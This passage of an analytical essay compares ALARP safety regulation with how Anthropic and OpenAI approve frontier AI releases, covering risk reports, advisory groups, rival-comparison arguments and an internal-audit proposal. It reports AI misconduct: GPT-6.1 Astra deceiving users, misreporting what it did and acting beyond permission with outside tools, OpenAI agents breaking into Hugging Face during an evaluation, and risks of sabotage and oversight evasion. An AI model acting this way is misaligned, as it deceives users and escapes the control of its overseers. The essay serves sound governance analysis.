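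The reforms are running late. The government planned to finalise the definition by the end of 2026, but Wangmo reports that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue by late September. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date. Outside the nuclear sector, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles of the three bands.

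### Fixed numbers

Aircraft designers work to a fixed criterion that a catastrophic system failure, such as one that prevents a safe landing, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reasoned that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

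Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about which failures are independent. Even with a fixed criterion, it therefore still matters who writes the estimate. The severity rating matters even more, because a "major" failure is allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major".

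Some fixed criteria use countable quantities. Britain, for example, limits the population around a proposed reactor with a formula that gives more weight to people living nearby. *Too Close To Home* (2026), an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives the unweighted benchmarks as 5,000 people per square kilometre in any 30-degree segment around the site and 1,000 across all segments together. A site either passes or fails, so developers can tell whether it qualifies, although the nuclear industry dislikes the rule. Choosing the benchmark still requires a judgement about acceptable risk, even though the count is easy to check.

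A fixed limit gives a company no reason to improve once it meets the limit. Under ALARP, a plant far below the limit must still install a £5,000 control that brings a £4,000 benefit. Britain's 1999 regulations on hazardous substances combined the two approaches. They set a maximum exposure for some substances and required employers to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Inspectors could measure exposure in the air, so the maximum was much easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of an explosion.

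### Putting a value on a life

The £2 million represents what society would spend on small reductions in risk for many people, not the price of a known person's life. If 100,000 people each face a one in 100,000 chance of death, spending £20 on each to remove that risk costs £2 million and prevents one death on average.

Accepting or rejecting a control implies a value for preventing a death, even if nobody states one. The £300,000 control costs about £6.7 million per death prevented on the original estimate and £67 million on the lower one. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that using consistent values would increase spending on safety in some areas and reduce it where the benefits don't justify the cost.

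This reply is weaker on fairness, because the company saves the money while workers and neighbours bear the risk. The upper limits and the disproportion factor partly compensate for that. HSE also takes into account how people die, and values preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

Critics also argue that the calculation is meaningless when nobody knows the probability, but a company often needs to know only which side of a threshold it is on. If experts put the chance of the explosion anywhere between one in 5,000 and one in 20,000 a year, the company must install the £300,000 control whichever estimate it uses, even though the highest is four times the lowest.

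If their estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in ten million, calculation can't show whether the risk is low enough. HSE then takes a precautionary approach and doesn't accept uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Good practice can guide decisions about familiar hazards, but not new ones, including those from AI models. In rare cases, regulators ban an activity because they don't trust any control. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, in 1967 because exposure to it was so hard to control.

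### Removing controls with "reverse ALARP"

A company normally uses ALARP to decide when it may stop adding controls. In "reverse ALARP", a company uses the same calculation to justify removing an existing control, arguing that the savings would grossly exceed the value of the extra risk.

Suppose the company bought the £300,000 control and then adopted the lower estimate, which puts the control's benefit at £360 a year. The purchase price is already spent, so only the upkeep counts. If upkeep costs £2,000 a year, that is less than six times the benefit, and the company must keep the control even though it would not have had to buy it under the lower estimate. If upkeep costs £10,000 a year, the ratio is about 28, and the company can argue for removing the control.

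HSE's main reply is that a cost-benefit calculation can't override good practice. If similar plants normally have the control, the company must keep it or replace it with something clearly as effective. This safeguard is sensible because a company that wants to save money has a reason to lower its estimate. It protects unusual controls less well, since a company that went beyond good practice may be free to return to it.

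A complete ban on removing controls would have drawbacks too. Some controls create dangers of their own, for example when workers have to enter a hazardous area to maintain them, and companies might hesitate to try a new control if they could never remove it. A better rule would let companies remove a control only after someone with no stake in the savings had checked the new estimate and the evidence behind the change.

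## Who signs off a frontier AI model inside the company?

At an AI developer, the person who checks a risk estimate usually works for the person who wants to release the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how they assess a model and approve its release. The chief executive normally makes the final decision, but shares it with one colleague at Anthropic and may delegate it at OpenAI. The two companies differ more in what the assessors can do and what the board is told.

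### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's main safety document is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and some that only staff use. It describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and assesses whether the benefits justify that risk.

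Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models may go ahead.

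After approving a report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the internal comments. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) describes the Trust as an independent body designed to hold Anthropic to its mission.

The experts who draft the report are assessors, but the chief executive and the RSO make the final decision on whether it is adequate and also accept the risk. Combining those roles can hide an assessor's doubts. Anthropic partly prevents this by sending the staff comments to the board and showing the full report to at least 200 employees. A written objection is therefore hard to conceal, though the board normally reads it only after the decision.

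Anthropic can also release a new model between two risk reports. If it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy makes the RSO responsible for approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but it provides for a round of staff comments only on the full risk reports. A company that releases models every month or two may therefore make several release decisions for each report that goes through the whole procedure.

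Sign-off can depend heavily on the company's own judgement, as a decision from February 2026 shows. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, once a model could automate AI research to a certain degree. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

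Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. This was sensible, because when a company can't tell with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is safer to do the extra work regardless.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's two jobs

The RSO oversees the policy's implementation and makes sure it has enough resources. The same person approves deployments, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations.

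Suppose that in spring the RSO gives the team building a chemical-weapons filter half the staff it asked for. In autumn, the internal experts report that the filter stops most attacks but is weak against questions split over many conversations. The RSO must then decide whether the assessment is adequate and the model can be released. Saying no would delay the launch and mean admitting that the spring decision was a mistake. This is a form of self-review, because the RSO's staffing decision shaped the filter. It is milder than an engineer certifying her own valve, since the RSO didn't write the filter.

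Combining the jobs has advantages. An officer who has followed the filter since spring will understand the experts' warning faster than a newcomer would. She can also move staff to fix the weakness, much as a senior procurement official can pay to fix a weakness in a weapon.

The chief executive's signature is a poor remedy for the overlap, because a chief executive has at least as much reason as the RSO to want the launch and will probably rely on the RSO for the technical judgement. Requiring the agreement of a third person who had no part in implementing the policy would help more.

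In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the policy's first year and found several small breaches. It had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of these breaches had compromised the safety of its models. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed work.

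The three-day delay was trivial, and the reason for the longer interval is plausible. But Anthropic itself wrote the rule, broke it, judged the breach harmless and then relaxed the rule. NASA's booster managers did something similar when they waived their own launch restriction before each flight. Anthropic at least published its findings, which gave outsiders a chance to object.

The current policy places some limits on the RSO. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive the report does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to protect staff who make reports against retaliation, and it updates the board on the reports every quarter.

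About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess the decisions themselves, so it could establish that the RSO received the experts' warning about the filter, but not whether she made the right decision.

### When the argument rests on rivals

A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires more senior approval, and both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

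This exception has mattered more since February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy. It had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but the argument is also convenient for any company that wants to release a model, since it can nearly always point to a rival. So it makes sense to require approval from people who don't run the business day to day.

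A report might argue that a model's risk is low in absolute terms and add that rivals' models are no safer. Two signatures are enough if the comparison is only a supporting argument, but the board and the Trust must agree if it is a major one. This distinction is the weak point, because the RSO is an approver and also interprets the policy, so she can influence whether her own approval is sufficient. The same problem arose with the armoured vehicle's fuel line.

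OpenAI handles the same argument differently. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's exception mainly changes who has to agree, and a developer could adopt both.

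### OpenAI's advisers

These conditions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version.

The 2025 framework gives the assessor's role to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI staff. The group reads a report on the model's capabilities and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, the company compiles a second report, on safeguards, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk.

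The framework says only that "we" compile the safeguards report, so the team that built a filter could also choose the evidence about it. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest improvements. It is supposed to keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts the residual risk and decides whether to deploy. It may also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". Otherwise the SAG could block any release by never finishing its review, but a deadline would prevent that without letting leadership skip the SAG's answer.

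Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. Regular rotation guards against members growing too close to the people they review, as it does for auditors, but a member who opposes a launch may need the same executives to reappoint her the following year.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how the SAG gained this position. OpenAI created a Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. It reassigned the team's first head in July 2024, and his successor left the role in early 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had by then consolidated "all governance" under the SAG and divided the preparedness work among several teams. The change separated judging the evidence from producing it, which is an improvement if SAG members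 don't also work on those teams.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This is a stronger written power than Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases. But Anthropic sends its board every risk report with the staff's objections, while OpenAI's framework does not require the company's leaders to tell the committee every time they reject the SAG's advice. If they do not tell it, the committee could be as uninformed as NASA's senior officials were before Challenger's launch.

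OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

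This last requirement is useful because it commits the approver in advance. If a model's release was justified on the grounds that nobody had found a reliable way around its filter, finding one should reopen the decision. Under the same framework, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, so a second board may also ask to see the reasoning.

Yoshino and Lemos propose stricter conditions, arguing that overseers need the power to make binding decisions, money that the company can't take back, and control over their own membership. The SAG fails at least two of these conditions, because its advice doesn't bind leadership and leadership chooses its members. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content decisions, so they naturally favour a model like their own. Their conditions are also meant for an outside body, but they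 help to show how much an internal adviser depends on the executives it advises.

### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI added further reviews after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments). Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

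An earlier review has an obvious advantage for AI because models can cause harm before release, whereas a relief valve is harmless until someone connects it to a reactor. The Hugging Face attack came from models that were still being tested, so a sign-off just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

The post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. If "may" means the people running a stage can choose whether to involve the SAG, they also choose whether anyone independent of them sees the evidence.

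OpenAI also wants safety cases for some of its training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grading system rewards desired results, which can also teach the model to cheat. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

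According to the AI commentator thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve such a case. The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. The summary names neither the case's author nor a separate assessor. The research lead's team knows the training run best, so it could easily end up writing a case that its own manager approves.

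Three signatures offer less protection if the people who sign report to the same manager. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. If the new head of safety and the research lead both answer to that vice-president, one person can put pressure on two of the three approvers. Such a head of safety would not qualify as independent at the highest grade of the carmakers' standard. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff as approvers, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

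The table shows who holds each role. For Anthropic, it describes the risk report, and for OpenAI, it separates model release from the training guidelines.

| | Anthropic, risk report | OpenAI, release | OpenAI, training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control author | Teams working under the RSO's oversight | Not named | Not named |
| Assessor | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group | No separate assessor named |
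| Approver | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designated person | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
| Board's part | Receives the report; must approve if comparison with rivals is central | Can review and reverse the decision | Not named |

Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after a "corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. The framework listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response, but it didn't say which would act in a given case. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model rated "high" risk could not be released, and work on one rated "critical" had to stop. With a rule like this, whoever assigns the rating largely makes the decision, as with hazards in the American military.

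### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

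The decision shows that internal testers can get bad news to someone with the power to stop a launch, and that this person can act on it. The engineers at Morton Thiokol raised concerns about the Challenger launch but failed to stop it. OpenAI also announced the cancellation and explained why, which makes it easier to hold the next model to the same standard.

The cancellation was not a severe test of the procedure, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later versions, so it didn't lose all of its investment. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the cancellation as a normal product decision and said the model would not have been good for users.

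The testers' case was also easier to make because they could show that the new model scored worse than the old one on the same kind of test. A model that behaves as well as its predecessor but is much more capable in chemistry would be harder to stop. Customers would like it, no score would have fallen, and the assessors would have to argue that its safeguards were no longer good enough. Cancelling such a model would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's assessors are independent.

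### Former staff and the company's reply

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the company needs a different culture, with the rigour of a nuclear plant, more than it needs another rule. He left after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his essay. He wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

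Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he saw a dozen launches from the inside. One person's account can't show how often haste changed a decision, and he may have seen more of the reports than of the discussions that followed. Still, his complaint is about time, and none of the roles in the table gives assessors enough time by itself. Even an assessor with a perfect reporting line may not read the safeguards report properly if it arrives two days before a launch.

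That same month a dispute began over whether safety staff could speak freely. OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board committee and the SAG, the three wrote that they had followed the company's working norms as they then stood. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before with each other and with outside safety organisations. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outsiders.

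OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers denied being the source of a leak to the press and said nobody had ever raised some of the rumoured allegations with them.

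Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI keeps the evidence private. Either way, the remaining assessors may become more cautious about what they write and whom they consult if they believe a colleague lost her job over safety work. Boeing surveyed its designees about such worries. OpenAI could run a similar anonymous survey of everyone who contributes to a safeguards report and give the results directly to the board committee.

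California makes a broader accusation in a lawsuit filed in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested that claim yet. A trial may reveal internal records that show what assessors recommended before particular releases and how leadership responded.

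### An auditor inside the company

The board of an AI developer depends on executives for most of what it knows about risk. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a partial remedy in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors would check whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board, as the third line does in the three lines model. They could find practices that are documented but not followed, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from staff.

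At OpenAI, for instance, an internal auditor with no training in chemistry could check, for each of the last ten releases, when the SAG received the safeguards report, what it recommended and whether leadership followed the advice. She could also check whether the product team had loosened a filter after launch without a new approval. The board would learn how often executives overrule their advisers and how much time the advisers get, the point on which Robinson's criticism and the company's reply are hardest to reconcile.

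Developers have accepted parts of this idea. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't say who conducts them or whether that person answers to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for each company to have an internal team that checks whether its controls work and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories.

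Schuett also points out that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the people who do it. An auditor who confirms that a filter went through every review has not shown that the filter is adequate, but directors might think she has. She would also need protection from the executives whose decisions she examines. The board committee would have to appoint her, set her budget and decide whether to keep her after a year, because if the chief executive had those powers, she would be in much the same position as a member of the SAG.

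## Can a threshold such as ALARP decide whether an AI model is released?

An internal auditor at OpenAI could confirm that the company's advisers had found a model's safeguards sufficient, but would find it harder to establish what "sufficient" meant. OpenAI and Anthropic state their release standards mostly in words, whereas ALARP at least comes with numerical upper limits on the risk of death.

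### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also do this during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

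OpenAI defines its capability levels fairly concretely. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI gives no such definition of "sufficiently". Its Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the possible harms, the evidence on safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The company also chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score it must reach. For example, it could require a chemical-weapons filter to block 90% of attacks or 99.9%.

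OpenAI first used the Critical level in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards, and customers had GPT-6 Astra before the end of the month. The framework allows this because its strictest rule, a halt, lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI itself can declare that condition met.

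The standards can still stop a release, as OpenAI points out with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model's faults showed up in tests, where it did worse than its predecessor.

### From a promise to an explanation

Anthropic's old promise to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level always had an escape clause, though it sounded more like a limit. Williams and Freund describe the clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

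Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead had to explain in each risk report whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. It still promises to maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For greater dangers, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, such as an argument that the developer's models won't carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely.

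Anthropic commits to following that recommendation only in certain cases. If it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival would soon have one, it would delay the model until it could make the strong argument. It would also delay the model if all its rivals at that level could make such an argument and its own safeguards were weaker than theirs.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep the industry safe, so by the company's own account anything less is not enough. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy at any time, so thezvi concludes that the policy rests on trust.

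Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept its promise and paused. Keeping the promise but using its escape clause would have given the company a reason to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. This is a good argument for candour, but it doesn't answer thezvi's objection, because a company can honestly explain that a risk is unacceptable and still release the model.

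### Acceptable levels under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes criteria for accepting risk and a safety margin. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the code and California's law. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce that risk. It sorts models into tiers by capability and then judges whether the safeguards match the tier.

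An engineer's safety margin is usually a quantity, such as the gap between the pressure a vessel can hold and the pressure it will be under in use. OpenAI's example of a margin is a rule for doubtful cases, under which it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable once a model has crossed the threshold.

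OpenAI's framework covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but gives no frequency for them. HSE's limit for major industrial sites covers accidents of almost the same size and includes a frequency of one in 5,000 a year.

| Part of ALARP | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework for the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
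| Upper limit on risk | No number; development halts at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards | None that applies whatever rivals do | "Acceptable risk levels", which OpenAI judges |
| Duty to keep reducing risk | Until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | Public goals, and an effort to match rivals' better safeguards | Until the risk is acceptable |
| Cost test | None stated | The model's benefits against its risks | None stated |
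| Outside enforcer | None for the framework itself | None for the policy itself | EU and Californian authorities |

Anthropic's weighing of benefits resembles ALARP's cost test, but the two make different comparisons. ALARP compares the cost of one more control with the risk it would remove, so a factory must still fit a cheap guard on its machines even if it makes a life-saving drug. If a developer weighs only a model's total benefits against its total risks, it could approve a very useful model that lacks a cheap safeguard.

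The last row of the table matters because California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this law, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did too. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may therefore be much harder to enforce.

### A model whose risk can be calculated

ALARP can work as a calculation for a narrow AI model. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors at HSE, applies it to a program that examines X-ray images of welds. The program classifies each weld as sound or as having one of three defects: cracks, porosity (gas pockets) or lack of penetration, where the weld doesn't go all the way through the joint.

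They compared three ways of inspecting the images: an inspector checked every image at £350 each, the program worked alone, or the inspector checked only the images in which the program detected a crack or a lack of penetration. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and the failures caused by missed defects.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Program alone | Program and inspector |
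|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The combined method beats the inspector overall if more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound and the three defects are equally common. The calculation assumes an inspector who never makes mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the program.

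The bottom row depends on the chance that the program will call a weld with a lack of penetration sound, a mistake it never made on the 60 test welds with that defect. It could still make that mistake, so the calculation starts by treating all four answers as equally likely and then updates on the test results, which gives a one in 64 chance. With an average failure cost of about £97,500, this adds about £1,500 per weld, more than the total difference between the program and the inspector.

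More testing could reduce that doubt. For 100 welds with a lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues put the value of removing all doubt about the program's reliability at £5,107. If further tests would cost more than they are worth, they consider the model's risk ALARP. This is a break-even test, but British law requires spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the ceiling on testing would be £51,070.

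### Why frontier models are harder

The weld program gives one of four answers, and the researchers know which is right. Unlike the weld program, a frontier model can produce almost any text or code, and some users will work hard to misuse it.

Suppose 50 people a year try to get help with a chemical weapon, and a filter stops 98% of them, so one gets through. If one in 100 who get through succeeds in an attack that kills 100 people, the expected toll is one death a year. A filter that stops 99% would prevent half a death a year, which is worth £1 million if preventing a death is valued at £2 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer should pay up to 10 times that, or £10 million a year, for the better filter.

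If only five people try and one in 1,000 of those who get through succeeds, the limit falls to £100,000. An upgrade that costs £2 million a year, which was compulsory under the first set of guesses, is then no longer required. Testers can measure how often the filter fails, but they can't measure how many people will try or how many will succeed.

Extreme harms make risk even harder to calculate. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. They see ALARP as a solution, because a developer could still release the model once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate.

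But if the harm were infinite, any control that made it less likely would be worth an infinite amount, and no cost would be disproportionate. A finite figure doesn't help much either, because nobody can tell by testing whether a control cuts the yearly probability by one in a billion or one in a trillion. If eight billion deaths are valued at £2 million each, or £16 quadrillion in total, the first reduction is worth £16 million a year and the second £16,000.

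Separate risks also have to be added up. OpenAI sets separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If each carried a one in 5,000 yearly chance of disaster, the total would be about three in 5,000. Anthropic requires an overall assessment, but there is no agreed way to add risks that are only rated "low". The same problem arises between companies, because everyone is exposed to every developer's models, whereas few people live beside a dozen chemical plants. If the twelve companies that METR found to have safety policies each just met HSE's limit for one site, a disaster with 50 deaths could be expected about once every 400 years.

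When HSE can't rely on the numbers, it looks to good practice, but the frontier AI field has barely begun to agree on what good practice is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Some of the new safety practices may also undermine established risk management.

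Developers borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its choice of risks to track. But developers can also follow one another in weakening their commitments, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to do so.

A regulator could still use ALARP's requirement that developers justify adding no further controls, which doesn't depend on an exact probability. A developer would list the further controls it had considered, what each would cost and why it had rejected them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If OpenAI had rejected another control with less overhead, an outsider could cite that figure and ask why.

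### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. By April 2026, it rated the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, and in August it raised the rating to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It had no plan to release its strongest internal model, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

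Anthropic's policy attaches no particular action to either rating, whereas in the American military a hazard that moves up one level can need a more senior signature. But if Anthropic determines that systems like its own pose a "high" absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, the policy requires it to also publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to alert the public.

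The same verbal rating can also cover very different probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes claims such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to evade oversight. If a catastrophe requires three independent, unlikely events, its chance is one in 1,000 if "unlikely" means 10%, but about one in 37 if it means 30%.

One advantage of a rating without consequences is that it gives a developer less reason to hide risks. Under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The August report is modest evidence that the company is more candid when an admission has fewer consequences. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic also disclosed that it had relied for eleven months on a classifier (a model that screens for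 dangerous requests) that wasn't fully working, and that it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

Anthropic could decide in advance what each rating requires, for example that a model rated "moderate" needs the board's approval. That would make the rating a real release criterion, but it would also restore the incentive to underrate the risk, unless someone else assigned the rating.

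### Comparing a model with its rivals

The case for marginal risk analysis starts from the sound principle that a decision should depend on what it changes. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without a filter, someone who wants a chemical weapon can use that model, and a stricter filter elsewhere prevents little. Anthropic also argues that a careful developer that pauses alone could lose the ability to do safety research.

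The comparison with rival models is much weaker for misalignment. If Anthropic's model sabotages the company's own research, the harm is no smaller because a rival's model might have done the same somewhere else. The risks from the two models add together.

Di Francesco and colleagues also compare risks, but in their case the program replaces the inspector, which removes the inspector's costs and errors. When Anthropic releases a new model, rivals don't withdraw theirs, so the risks from those models remain.

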